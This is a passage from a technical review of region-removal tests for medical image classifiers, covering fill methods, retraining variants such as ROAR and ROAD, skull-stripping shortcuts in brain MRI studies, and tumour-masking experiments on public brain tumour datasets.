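The same formula works for a class probability. If the probability of "glioma" drops from 0.97 to 0.71, as in the earlier example, and removing the control region lowers it to 0.90, then u is 0.26 − 0.07, or 0.19. Because the formula uses absolute values, it can hide a difference in direction. If removing the tumour lowers a probability from 0.60 to 0.40 and removing the control region raises it to 0.80, u is zero even though the effects are opposite. It is therefore sensible to report the signed changes alongside u.

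On average, replacing the ventricle changed R(2+1)D's estimate 6.0 times as much as replacing the control cells did. For VideoMAE the ratio was 2.0. In a separate set of children's scans, R(2+1)D's ratio was 3.4.

A small effect might only mean that the network uses something outside the expert's tracing. To check, Han and Kim also removed the parts of the image outside the ventricle that a heatmap had highlighted as important. The videos fall into four groups, according to whether each removal changes the estimate. The table merges the two groups in which removing the ventricle changes it.

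| Ventricle matters | Highlighted region outside it matters | VideoMAE | R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | about 35% | about 82% |
| No | Yes | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| No | No | 62% | 13% |

So for most videos, neither removal had much effect on VideoMAE. The network may draw on many regions at once, so that removing any one of them has little effect. Han and Kim add that a network could get equivalent information from the heart muscle around the ventricle. The heatmaps barely showed the difference between the networks. Their overlap with the ventricle was 3.55 times the chance level for VideoMAE and 4.20 times for R(2+1)D.

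Because the fill is random, Han and Kim repeated the whole procedure in two independent batches, A and B, with three random draws in each. They estimated reliability as

λ = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B)/2)

which is the share of the variation in u that comes from real differences between videos. It was between 0.90 and 0.98. A high value means that the result is repeatable, but a badly chosen control would give a repeatable result too.

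A weakness of this control is that its cells may be scattered across the frame, because the program picked them individually at random, while the ventricle is one compact block. Song and colleagues' bird experiment shows how much this difference can matter, although it involved retraining and the size of the bias here is unknown. A shifted copy of the ventricle's shape would have been a closer match.

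Han and Kim interpret u as dependence on the ventricle's structure rather than its brightness or position. This seems too narrow, because the fill probably also brightens the region. Blood looks dark on ultrasound, and the fill comes from outside the ventricle and excludes the darkest pixels. Similarly, replacing a bright tumour with sampled tissue would darken the region, so this method cannot separate structure from brightness there either.

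A tumour usually extends through several slices, so a test on a classifier that takes the whole volume has to remove it from all of them. When Han and Kim removed the ventricle from only the two video frames that the expert had traced, VideoMAE's estimate changed no more than it did with the control (the ratio was 0.95), and 95% of videos fell into the group where nothing mattered. The network had used the other 30 frames. Removing the ventricle from all 32 frames gave the ratio of 2.0.

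### Keeping the classifier or retraining it

In a fixed-model test, the experimenter trains the classifier on whole images and removes regions only at test time. This tests the classifier of interest, but distribution shift can severely distort the result. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs with the same proportion of missing pixels reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it in that form.

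Hooker and colleagues concluded that a removal test should include retraining. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), compares heatmap methods by removing each heatmap's highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, retraining, and measuring how far accuracy falls. They trained five networks for each setting because the accuracy of any single run may be slightly high or low by chance.

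A retraining test answers a different question, as their own artificial example shows. It has 16 input values, of which only the first four carry any trace of the label:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of the vector a are nonzero. The noise η affects all 16 values through the vector d, while the noise ε is separate for each value. As Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 values without label information from the input to a fitted linear model, its accuracy soon fell. With retraining, accuracy held up until they began to remove the four informative values.

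They blame the early fall on testing without retraining, but the fitted model does use those 12 values. They contain the shared noise η, and the best linear model weights them so as to subtract that noise from the four values that matter. The retrained model can cancel the noise using the four values alone. The fixed-model test correctly found what the first model depended on, and the retraining test correctly found where the information was.

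The equivalent in a brain scan might be a network that compares a tumour's brightness with that of normal white matter. White matter alone might contain no information about the tumour type, yet removing it would disrupt the network's predictions.

If accuracy stays high after retraining without the tumour, the rest of the image contains enough information to predict the label, whether or not the original classifier used that information. If accuracy falls, the tumour contained information that a network of this design could not recover from the rest of the image. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, and that accuracy may not fall as long as the same information remains elsewhere in the image. They suggest removing progressively more of the image and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

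### ROAD and later replies

The leak through the outline was the main criticism of ROAR. Rong and colleagues proposed a replacement called ROAD, for "remove and debias", which uses their neighbour-averaging fill and skips retraining. They ranked eight heatmap methods on CIFAR-10 with and without retraining, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation was 0.15 with a single fill colour and 0.84 with the new fill. When they removed the least important pixels first, it rose from 0.09 to 0.94. ROAD took less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

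This is good evidence that the fill matters, but weaker evidence that brain MRI experiments can skip retraining. Two tests can rank eight methods in the same order and still give different sizes for every drop. The missing pixels also came from small photographs, where neighbouring pixels are very similar, and a hole the size of a tumour is much harder to fill convincingly.

Song and colleagues later found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry heatmaps, which lead to pixels being removed in connected patches. They smoothed heatmaps with simple filters that had no access to the network or the image. Smoothing cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 150 of 162 comparisons under ROAR and 154 of 162 under ROAD. In their two-pixel example, each pixel is a coin flip and the label equals the first pixel. If the heatmap marks the pixel the model relies on, the second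 pixel will sometimes be removed, leaving the label readable from the first. A heatmap that always marks the first pixel, regardless of the model, gets a better score because removing that pixel destroys the label every time.

Comparisons between anatomical regions should therefore use removed areas of similar size and shape. If removing the tumour lowers a retrained network's accuracy more than removing the same number of scattered pixels, the tumour's compactness may be part of the reason. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), another variant of ROAR, links several criticisms of ROAR to its use of one fixed fill value.

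As a compromise, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune the classifier once on images with random parts missing, then use it for every removal test. The outlines of these random holes reveal nothing about the label, and the fine-tuning makes the test images closer to what the network was trained on. The tests may not remove more than β, the largest fraction of the image removed during fine-tuning. To check the method, Zheng and colleagues degraded good heatmaps by known amounts, and F-Fidelity ranked the results by quality more accurately than earlier measures did.

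For brain scans, the random holes should resemble those in the test, so they should be tumour-sized, placed anywhere in the head and filled the same way. The limit β also has to be large enough for the test to remove a whole tumour. With β = 0.1, the test could remove only 5,017 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 slice, leaving more than a third of an 8,000-pixel tumour intact. Fine-tuning also changes the classifier, and training on images with holes may teach it to rely on a wider range of regions. Running the original and fine-tuned networks on the same whole and ablated images would show how much their predictions differ.

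| Question | Train on | Test on | Fill and control | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this classifier depend on the tumour region? | Whole images, no retraining | Images without the tumour | Sampled or synthetic tissue; same-shaped hole elsewhere | Distribution shift |
| How much of the change comes from the hole itself? | Whole images, no retraining | Images with a hole in healthy tissue | Same fill, size and shape as the tumour hole | The control region may contain a cue |
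| Does the rest of the scan contain information about the label? | Images without the tumour | Images without the tumour | A fill that hides the outline; a classifier trained on masks alone | The original classifier may not use that information |
| Does the tumour region contain information about the label? | The tumour region only | The tumour region only | One fill for everything else; a classifier trained on masks alone | The outline also carries information |
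| Would the classifier depend on the tumour if it were used to holes? | Whole images, then fine-tuning with random holes | Images without the tumour, and controls | Same fill and range of hole sizes in training and test | Fine-tuning may change what the classifier relies on |

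## Removing the skull and background

The skull and background are usually the easiest parts of a brain scan to test, because removing them does not require a tumour mask and a classifier that identifies disease from brain tissue should be about as accurate without them. However, the brain mask used to remove them may not follow the brain closely. Skull-stripping also gives the brain a sharp black outline, which a network can learn to use to classify scans.

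### Running the test

It helps to have two masks for each image. Let H be 1 everywhere in the head and 0 in the air around it, and let B be 1 in the brain and 0 elsewhere. Together they divide the image into three parts:

air = 1 − H

skull, scalp and face = H · (1 − B)

brain = B

If accuracy falls when only the air is removed, the classifier probably depends on framing, printed text or other traces of the image's source. If accuracy falls when only the skull, scalp and face are removed, the classifier more likely depends on an anatomical cue. Removing both at once does not distinguish between these explanations.

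The masks need checking before anything is removed. The simplest way is to draw their outlines over a sample of images from every class, viewing plane and source. Where a tumour mask T is available, the experimenter can also calculate how much of each tumour lies outside the brain mask:

share of tumour lost = (number of pixels in T but not in B) / (number of pixels in T)

The share of tumour lying outside the mask is most useful when reported separately for each tumour type. If a quarter of the average meningioma lies outside the mask, removing the skull also removes that quarter.

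Brightness scaling should use values from the intact image, because removing the bright scalp fat first would make the whole brain brighter.

The last step is the complement, in which the experimenter blanks the brain, keeps everything else and runs the classifier again. A classifier that uses only brain tissue should keep its accuracy in the main test and fall to chance in the complement. The fall is weak evidence on its own, though, because even a network that normally relies on the skull might fail on a scan with the brain blanked out, which is unlike the scans it was trained on (distribution shift).

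### When a tumour touches the skull

Skull-stripping programs have long had trouble with tumours. Bauer, Nolte and Reyes (2012), in *Skull-stripping for tumor-bearing brain images*, reported that existing programs did poorly on such scans, especially when the tumour was very close to the skull. Routine clinical scans added to the difficulty because they often have thick slices or cover only part of the head.

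Ranjbar, Singleton and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Automatic Whole Brain Extraction on Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, give two reasons why programs that remove the skull can make errors on scans of patients with brain tumours. Some programs fit a reference brain, or atlas, to the patient's scan and copy its outline across. The atlas describes a healthy brain, so the fit can fail when a large tumour has changed the anatomy. Other programs search for the brain's edge directly, and glioblastomas often grow near that edge.

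Their own solution was a neural network trained on 586 patients with brain tumours, and they compared its masks with hand-drawn ones for 30 other patients. The version that used FLAIR scans captured 96.4% of the brain tissue on average, whereas MONSTR, an atlas-based program with a good record on tumours, captured 88.2%. MONSTR included the tumours but made mistakes elsewhere, particularly at the top and bottom of the brain. A mask that looks right in a middle slice may therefore be wrong near the base of the brain, where pituitary tumours appear.

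Even an accurate brain mask can remove tumour tissue. For their hand-drawn masks, Ranjbar and colleagues defined the brain as grey matter, white matter, the cerebellum and the fluid in and around the brain. This definition doesn't include the pituitary gland or the membranes from which meningiomas grow. Pituitary tumours and meningiomas, two of the three tumour types in the Figshare dataset, could therefore lie partly outside a mask that meets it.

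One remedy is to keep every pixel that is in either the brain mask or the tumour mask. This is adequate for testing a fixed model. If the classifier is retrained, however, the outline of the kept region could reveal the tumour type, because a kept tumour may form a bulge, just as a removed one may leave a dent.

### Head masks that pass for brain masks

Most skull-stripping programs are designed for whole volumes, but the Figshare and Kaggle collections consist of separate slices. Experimenters using them often need a simpler method, and the resulting "brain mask" may include the skull.

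Asare uses what he calls an approximate brain mask. His program smooths the slice, then applies Otsu's method, which chooses the brightness threshold that best divides the pixels into dark and bright groups. The program then keeps the largest connected bright area, fills any holes and expands the edge by three pixels.

None of these steps distinguishes brain from scalp. Both are much brighter than air on a T1 scan, so both usually fall in the bright group. The bone between them is dark, but smoothing can bridge a thin gap, and the two areas may also join around the face and neck. If the scalp remains a separate closed ring and is the largest bright area, filling the hole inside it produces a mask of the whole head. The method isolates the brain only if the brain is separate from the scalp and larger than it. Asare's masks therefore probably cover the whole head in most images, and perhaps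 only the brain in some.

A quick way to tell a head mask from a brain mask is to look for the bright rim of scalp fat inside it. A head mask is also noticeably larger than a brain mask on an axial slice. If a dataset contains both kinds, the experimenter should count them by class, because a mixture that differs between classes gives a retrained classifier another cue.

### Information in the background that the networks barely use

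Asare ran the test and its complement on the Kaggle collection, setting the removed pixels to zero. He tested six fine-tuned networks, plus three more training runs with different image sizes or settings. None of the models was trained on masked images.

Removing everything outside the mask lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, or 6 to 21 extra errors on 1,600 images. The drop was statistically significant in eight of the nine runs. With only the background left, accuracy was 25.8 to 40.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

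Asare's simple classifiers were logistic regressions. They predicted the class from features, the lists of numbers that three pretrained networks computed without fine-tuning. He trained and tested separate classifiers for whole images, the area inside the mask, and the area outside it.

| Network | How Asare used it | Whole image | Inside the mask | Outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | Fine-tuned on whole images | 95.0% | 94.1% | 27.7% |
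| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | Frozen, with logistic regression | 91.5% | 90.8% | 84.1% |
| DINOv2-L | Fine-tuned on whole images | 94.8% | 94.4% | 32.4% |
| DINOv2-L | Frozen, with logistic regression | 93.0% | 93.4% | 88.5% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | Fine-tuned on whole images | 95.4% | 94.1% | 25.9% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | Frozen, with logistic regression | 93.8% | 94.4% | 85.3% |

The background is informative, but brain tumour classifiers do not work by relying on it. Both experiments are needed to see this, because someone who had run only the logistic regressions might have concluded that the classifiers rely on the background, and someone who had run only the fine-tuned networks might have concluded that it was uninformative.

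Several things could make the background informative. The blanked area has the shape of the head, so it shows the viewing plane, the approximate level of the slice and how tightly the image is cropped. The link between source and class probably also helps, as do the copies in the training folder, which have the same background. Training a logistic regression on the masks alone would show how much of the 84 to 88% comes from the shape of the blanked area.

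The near-chance results of the fine-tuned networks are harder to interpret. Each class has 400 test images, so a network that always gave the same answer would get 400 right. The lowest-scoring networks got 413 or 414 right, which is what one would expect if they gave almost every image the same label. They could do that because they ignore the background, or because an image with no head in it is too unfamiliar for them to classify. The scores also vary with training choices unrelated to disease. ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny got 27.7% when trained on images 224 pixels wide and 40.3% when the width was 448 pixels.

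The small loss inside the mask is better evidence, because those images still look much like the training images. It shows that the networks don't need whatever Asare removed. But if that was mostly air, the result is only weak evidence about whether they use the skull and scalp, which would have been present in both versions of the image. A network that recognised meningiomas by changes in the adjacent bone could pass this test easily.

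Nor does the result clear the networks of using image source. Asare took the features that the six fine-tuned networks computed from whole tumour images and predicted from them whether each image came from Figshare or SARTAJ. He was right 82 to 86% of the time, compared with 71% for always choosing the larger source. Traces of the source may well be inside the head too, for example in the contrast or sharpness of the tissue. (His heatmaps give a different picture for three of the networks, with about a third or more of their weight near the image border.)

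### The brain's outline as a new cue

Even with a proper brain mask, skull-stripping creates a problem by making the brain's surface the longest and sharpest edge in the image, where tissue meets pure black. In the original scan, that surface is one boundary among many, next to fluid, membranes and bone.

Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, saw the effect in heatmaps. They trained networks to distinguish 128 people with Alzheimer's disease from 290 healthy people, using 642 T1 volumes from a single scanner. When the scans included the skull, the heatmaps were brightest in the scalp and skull. When the researchers removed the skull with a standard program and trained new networks, the brightest areas moved to the new edge at the surface of the brain.

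Stripping also improved balanced accuracy by 4.5 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers aligned the scans. The best result with the skull was 77.6% and the best without it was 82.1%. The researchers had no separate test set and chose their models on the same held-out scans they used to measure accuracy, so these figures are probably a little high.

Three years later, the same team tested the outline directly. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) used 990 ADNI volumes from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy controls. The two sets were matched for age and sex, and no participant's scans appeared in more than one data split.

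The researchers aligned every volume to a standard brain and made a skull-stripped copy using brain masks from the program SIENAX. They then binarised both versions, turning every voxel above a brightness threshold white and every other voxel black. This removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps shapes. They used thresholds of 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter, which gave eight versions of each scan, including the two that were not binarised.

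For each version, the researchers trained the same small network up to 30 times, using ten different divisions of the data and three random starting points. The table gives the mean accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

| Version of the scan | With skull | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Full contrast | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Binarised at 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Binarised at 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Binarised at 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

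At the lowest threshold, a stripped scan is little more than a white silhouette of the brain. Networks trained on these silhouettes still reached 78.1%, so their improvement over guessing was almost nine-tenths of that achieved with the full scans. The higher thresholds also reveal the fluid-filled ventricles and, at 41.25%, the hippocampus. With those shapes visible, networks classified the binarised scans as well as the originals.

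Tinauer and colleagues compared each version with the full-contrast stripped scans using McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the cases that only one of them gets right. Of 600 comparisons of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, 120 remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Only 20 of those involved the three stripped, binarised versions or the unstripped version binarised at 41.25%. The other 100 involved the other three unstripped versions.

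The versions may still perform differently, even though no difference was significant. Each test set held about 300 scans from roughly 54 people, and scans of the same person are not independent, so a test of that size could easily miss a real difference of three points. It is safer to conclude that grey and white matter contrast added little for this network, which is small (0.3 million parameters) and which the researchers had tuned on the stripped scans.

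This was also a retraining test, so it does not show that the networks trained on full-contrast stripped scans relied on the silhouette. To look for evidence of that, the researchers compared heatmaps. Those from full-contrast stripped scans correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those from binarised stripped scans, but at only 0.08 to 0.23 with those from scans that included the skull.

The full-contrast and binarised stripped scans led to similar but far from identical heatmaps. The researchers marked the areas that accounted for the top 40% of each heatmap's total, and the overlap between the two kinds of scan was 24 to 31% of their combined marked area. It is hard to say whether that is high without knowing how well two networks trained on the same images would agree. The heatmaps support the idea that the full-contrast networks used the brain's outline, but they don't show how much the networks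 relied on it.

### Brain shape across databases

The brain's outline can mislead a classifier even when the disease does not change the brain's shape. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that networks used brain shape to classify scans from different databases when shape was clinically irrelevant to the task. This matters most when patients and healthy people come from different databases.

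Brain outlines can be aligned before training. Standard pipelines often use affine registration, which can only shift, rotate, scale and shear the whole brain. Deformable registration can also move different parts of the brain by different amounts, so it can make the outlines match. Wargnier Dauchelle and colleagues, who propose this alignment, report that it removed the effect of brain shape from the classification.

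The Alzheimer's experiment suggests that registration doesn't always remove the information in the brain's outline. Tinauer and colleagues applied non-linear registration, a deformable method, to every ADNI scan, and classification from the silhouettes still reached 78.1% accuracy. They note that registration doesn't fully correct for shrinkage, which varies from one part of the brain to another. The difference in results may also depend on how closely each registration method fits the outer contour.

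To test whether registration has worked in a given dataset, an experimenter can train a classifier on the registered brain masks alone, using a patient-disjoint split. If the classifier does better than chance, the outlines still carry information about the label.

Deformable registration has drawbacks for tumour scans. It may stretch or squeeze the tumour, and it has to match a brain with a tumour to a reference brain without one. It would be sensible to inspect the tumours afterwards and to train the classifier with and without registration.

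### How brightness scaling can sharpen or soften the edge

How much the outline matters also depends on how the researcher rescales the image after stripping. Pereira, Meier and colleagues (2018) discovered this by accident in *Automatic brain tumor grading from MRI data using convolutional neural networks*, while training networks to separate glioblastomas from lower-grade gliomas. They used scans of 285 BraTS patients, with zeros in place of the skull.

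The researchers first standardised each scan over the whole volume, subtracting the mean from every voxel and dividing by the standard deviation. The networks performed well, but heatmaps showed strong responses along the border of the brain, which should not indicate the grade of a tumour. When the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation inside the brain only, the border mostly disappeared from the heatmaps.

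A made-up example shows why the change matters. Suppose the brain fills a quarter of the volume and has a mean brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and everything else is 0. Over the whole volume, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is about 44. After standardisation, the background is at −0.56 and average brain tissue is at 1.69, so the step at the brain's edge is 2.25. That is about five times the standard deviation within the brain, which is now 0.45.

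If the program standardises the scan using the brain's own mean and standard deviation and leaves the background at 0, average brain tissue is also at 0, so on average there is no step at the edge. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the negative background values caused the problem. In the example, however, the step is already five times the variation in the tissue before standardisation, so scaling over the whole volume only preserves an edge that stripping created.

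Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Networks that received the whole brain were 89.5% accurate under both scaling methods. Networks that received only a box around the tumour improved from 87.7% to 93.0% with the new scaling, which amounts to only three more correct answers in a test set of 57 patients.

The scaling also determines how bright a zero fill looks. Zeros match average brain tissue if the scan was standardised using only brain voxels, but if it was standardised over the whole volume, they are darker than nearly all brain tissue and brighter than the background.

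### Is the outline a sign of disease?

Tinauer and colleagues describe their result as shortcut learning and a Clever Hans effect, but a network that measures the size and shape of the brain may be doing something medically reasonable, if rather crude. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume, especially that of the hippocampus, as a marker of the disease.

The group's own earlier work supports the objection. In 2022 they gave a logistic regression only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles. It reached a balanced accuracy of 82.0%, about the same as their best conventional network. The program that measured the volumes did not use the masks they used to strip the networks' scans, so quirks of those masks cannot explain the result.

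The comparison between stripped and unstripped scans supports the same conclusion. The brain mask is calculated from the original scan, so stripping cannot add information about the diagnosis unless someone corrected the masks by hand knowing who was ill, or used different settings for patients and controls. The ten-point gain from stripping must therefore mean that the outline became easier for a small network to learn from. Binarising the scans at the highest threshold gave a gain of about seven points with the skull still in place, probably for a similar reason.

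The argument for calling it a shortcut is that skull-stripping programs also affect the outline. Tinauer and colleagues noted in 2022 that these programs can behave differently in different groups of patients. A program that cuts slightly too deep in brains with wide fluid spaces would exaggerate the difference between patients and controls, and a network trained on its output might fail at a hospital that uses another program. Small errors are enough, because shaving one millimetre off the surface of a sphere with the volume of a typical brain, about 1,200 millilitres, removes about 4.5% of the volume.

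Shrinkage is also a poor guide to which disease someone has, because brains shrink with normal ageing and in other kinds of dementia. Matching the groups for age, as in the ADNI experiment, controls for ageing but not for other dementias. A network that depends mainly on overall shrinkage could separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people but be little help in distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, which is the harder clinical problem.

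It therefore seems fair to call the outline a shortcut where it depends on the program, but too strong where it reflects real shrinkage. None of these experiments measures the two parts separately. Strong dependence on the outline would be more suspicious in a tumour classifier, because although a large tumour can push the brain's surface outwards, there is much less reason to expect the whole outline to indicate the tumour's type.

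An experimenter can get some way towards separating them with a fixed-model test. The idea is to change the outline of the test scans without changing the patient:

- Strip the same scans with a second program and count how many predictions change.
- Expand or shrink every brain mask by one or two voxels and see whether predictions shift steadily towards "healthy" or "Alzheimer's".
- Leave the mask alone and fade the edge gradually to black, which keeps the volume nearly the same but removes the sharp boundary.

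If the predictions hardly change when the brain mask is altered slightly, the network probably doesn't depend on the mask's fine details. If shrinking every mask by one voxel makes the network classify many healthy people as having Alzheimer's, it is sensitive to a quantity that the choice of masking software can change. The predictions of any network that measures volume should change somewhat, so the size of the change matters. A useful comparison is the change in predictions between two scans of the same healthy person.

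Another approach is to leave the skull in and discourage the network from using it. In their 2022 study, Tinauer and colleagues calculated a heatmap at every training step and added a term to the training objective that rewarded relevance inside the brain:

loss = classification error − Σ (R · M)

R is the heatmap and M is the brain mask. The heatmap's total is fixed, so more relevance inside the brain means less outside it. Networks trained this way reached a balanced accuracy of 80.7 to 86.2%, and their heatmaps concentrated deep in the brain, beside the ventricles.

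Training on unstripped scans avoids the artificial edge. But this training also forces the heatmaps to leave out the skull, so they are no longer independent evidence that the network ignores it. The researchers also kept only models with at least 90% of their relevance inside the mask. Removing the skull from the test scans and filling the space with a brightness close to that of the surrounding tissue would be a more independent check.

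## Removing the tumour, or everything else

Removing the skull from a scan should barely reduce a brain tumour classifier's accuracy, while removing the tumour should reduce it a lot. On the public MRI collections, however, classifiers keep most of their accuracy after the tumour is removed. A tumour also changes tissue outside the outline that a radiologist draws, so this result does not prove that the classifiers rely on a shortcut. The choice of slice can reveal the answer too, because somebody picked it to show the tumour.

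### Running both tests

Let T be the tumour mask, and let T_d be the same mask widened by d pixels in every direction. The experimenter makes two new images from each slice:

tumour removed = x · (1 − T_d) + r · T_d

tumour only = x · T_d + r · (1 − T_d)

As before, x is the slice after brightness scaling and r is the fill. The tumour-removed image tests whether the network can classify the slice without the tumour, and the tumour-only image tests whether it can do so from the tumour alone.

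It is best to fill the hole at the original resolution, then shrink the slice. Shrinking a slice from 512 to 224 pixels blends about 2.3 old pixels into each new one in each direction, so some of the tumour's brightness spreads past its outline. A mask shrunk separately and applied later will miss that rim.

The network then classifies four versions of each slice: the original, one without the tumour, one with only the tumour, and a control with a hole elsewhere in the head. Recording the probability of every class, separately for each tumour type, shows which class the network chooses instead when a removal changes its answer. If the network has a "no tumour" class and does detect tumours, it should assign many slices to that class once the tumour is removed.

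Removing a tumour usually changes a small part of the slice, while keeping only the tumour replaces nearly all of it, so the tumour-only image is less like the scans the network was trained on. A poor tumour-only score is therefore much weaker evidence about which regions the network depends on than a good tumour-removed score, unless someone also trains a network on tumour-only images.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used a design that covers both cases, on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. They trained networks on five versions of each dataset:

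- whole images
- images without the region of interest, cut out along its exact outline
- images without a rectangle around the region
- the region alone, along its outline
- the rectangle alone

They then tested every network on every version. The fixed-model test uses the networks trained on whole images, and the retraining test uses each network on the version it was trained on. Cutting out a rectangle hides the region's shape, but not its position or rough size.

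The measure was the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, and the results were roughly consistent with that. Networks reached 0.68 on whole images and 0.78 on the disc alone, but 0.58 with the disc cut out along its outline and 0.44 with a rectangle cut out.

The chest X-ray results were more worrying, because networks trained on whole images did better when tested on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs. For pneumonia, networks trained on images with the lung rectangle removed reached at least 0.74. Logistic regression on the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60, so the images without lungs held predictive information beyond those three facts.

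Some chest diseases are visible outside the lungs, such as fluid in the space around them. Sourget and colleagues therefore gave a radiology resident 75 images with different parts masked, to test whether a person could still make the diagnosis from real signs of disease. The same check would be useful for brain tumours. If a radiologist can name the tumour type after the tumour has been painted over, a network that does so is not necessarily relying on spurious cues.

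### How far the tumour reaches beyond its mask

A large tumour can push the midline of the brain to one side, squeeze the nearest fluid-filled ventricle and flatten the folds of the cortex. Most masks include none of these changes, so painting over the tumour leaves them in the scan. A network that still answers correctly may be responding to these effects of the disease.

Swelling around a tumour also helps identify its type. *Content-Based Image Retrieval Using Spatial Layout Information* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2014), which uses the Figshare slices, reports that gliomas usually have swollen tissue (oedema) around them, while meningiomas and pituitary tumours usually do not. Any swelling left outside the mask would therefore be valid evidence for "glioma".

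Widening the mask removes more of these signs, but it also removes neighbouring tissue that helps to identify the tumour. Cheng and colleagues tried several margins. They used brightness histograms, co-occurrence matrices (which record how often pairs of brightness values occur side by side) and a bag-of-words model (which counts typical small patches). The table gives accuracy on new patients.

| Margin around the tumour | Brightness histogram | Co-occurrence matrix | Bag of words |
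|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.2% | 83.5% |
| 8 pixels (4 mm) | 82.3% | 84.8% | 88.2% |
| 16 pixels (8 mm) | 80.4% | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| 32 pixels (16 mm) | 78.7% | 82.4% | 87.3% |

The nearest 4 millimetres provided all of the gain, mostly in telling meningiomas and pituitary tumours apart. With the histograms, the share of pituitary tumours classified correctly rose from 53.5% to 75.8%, and that of meningiomas from 60.5% to 74.0%. The share for gliomas barely changed (88.5% to 90.5%). An 8-pixel margin in a removal test would therefore remove some of the best evidence for distinguishing meningiomas from pituitary tumours. These features ignore where in the head a patch lies, so a deep network may get more information from tissue farther away than they did.

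It is more informative to try several margins, for example 0, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and to widen a control hole by the same amounts, because no single margin is right. If accuracy falls sharply over the first few pixels around the tumour but not around the control, the network was probably using a leftover rim of the tumour or the tissue right next to it. If accuracy hardly falls at any width, the cue lies farther away. Sourget and colleagues plotted performance against mask width for the chest X-rays, and for most diseases the largest drop came only when the widened mask covered most of the image.

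The BraTS masks label swelling separately from the rest of the tumour, so an experimenter can remove the solid tumour first and the swelling afterwards. Displaced tissue has no mask, but the experimenter can measure the midline shift in each patient and compare accuracy after removal between patients with and without a visible shift. Tumours that displace more tissue also tend to be larger and leave larger holes, so the comparison should be between tumours of similar size.

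### Forty-four networks on the Figshare slices

Li and Oluwadare built six inputs from each slice and its expert mask: the whole slice, the tumour only, the tumour plus a margin, the non-tumour part only, the slice with the tumour removed, and the slice with a shifted hole to control for artefacts. They do not explain how "non-tumour only" differs from "tumour removed", though the difference is probably in how the removed area is filled. They report scores for only two of the six, with balanced accuracies of about 0.80 to 0.93 on the non-tumour part and 0.36 to 0.48 on the tumour alone.

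For comparison, the four network designs in their main experiment scored 0.92 to 0.95 on whole slices from new patients, and 0.97 to 0.98 when training and test patients overlapped. Removing the tumour may therefore have barely lowered some networks' scores and lowered others by more than 15 points. We can't tell how much each network's score fell, because the ranges before and after removal don't match scores to individual networks.

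Some of the 44 networks also seem to have trained on other slices from the test patients, since Li and Oluwadare mention that part of the benefit of such training persisted when only non-tumour tissue was visible. Each patient in Figshare has only one type of tumour, so a network that recognises a patient's head can identify the tumour type without seeing the tumour. This may partly explain the upper end of the range.

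The tumour contains more information about its type than the deep networks' scores of 0.36 to 0.48 suggest. Cheng and colleagues' 2015 classifiers, which used conventional methods, also worked on the tumour region alone, with training and test patients kept apart. Their balanced accuracy comes to 0.68 with brightness histograms and 0.81 with the bag-of-words model. The deep networks failed to use this information when the tumour appeared on a blank field, which was absent from their training data.

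Li and Oluwadare likewise warn that the responses to heavily masked slices do not establish which region the networks located or whether they recognised the patient. That caution applies mainly to the tumour-only score. The non-tumour score is harder to dismiss because distribution shift normally lowers accuracy, yet the networks still usually classified the tumour type correctly with the tumour removed.

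It is less certain whether networks also use the surroundings when the tumour is visible. A network might rely on the tumour in whole slices and fall back on the surroundings only when the tumour is missing. To test this, the experimenter can cut out a glioma, paste it in place of a meningioma of similar size in another patient's slice, and check whether the network's answer matches the tumour or the surroundings. Pasting the horse photographs' source tag onto a Ferrari uses the same idea. The slice still looks like a head, so the distribution shift should be milder than with a blank field. Pasting in a second meningioma controls for the seam. Matching the brightness of the two slices also matters, because a patch that is too bright could change the answer by itself.

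### Covering the tumour with ordinary brightness

Duong and colleagues used a gentler method of removing tumours on the four-class Kaggle collection, where the classifiers could output "no tumour". In the images from Figshare, they covered each tumour and an 8-pixel margin around it with the median brightness of the patient's head. They had trained the classifiers on intact images of other patients. Each classifier was a small classification head on top of a frozen network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The table gives the average over four such networks.

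| Head | Tumour visible | Tumour covered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 87.3% | 84.7% | 2.6 points |
| Small conventional network | 85.6% | 83.0% | 2.6 points |
| Simulated quantum circuit | 80.6% | 78.9% | 1.7 points |

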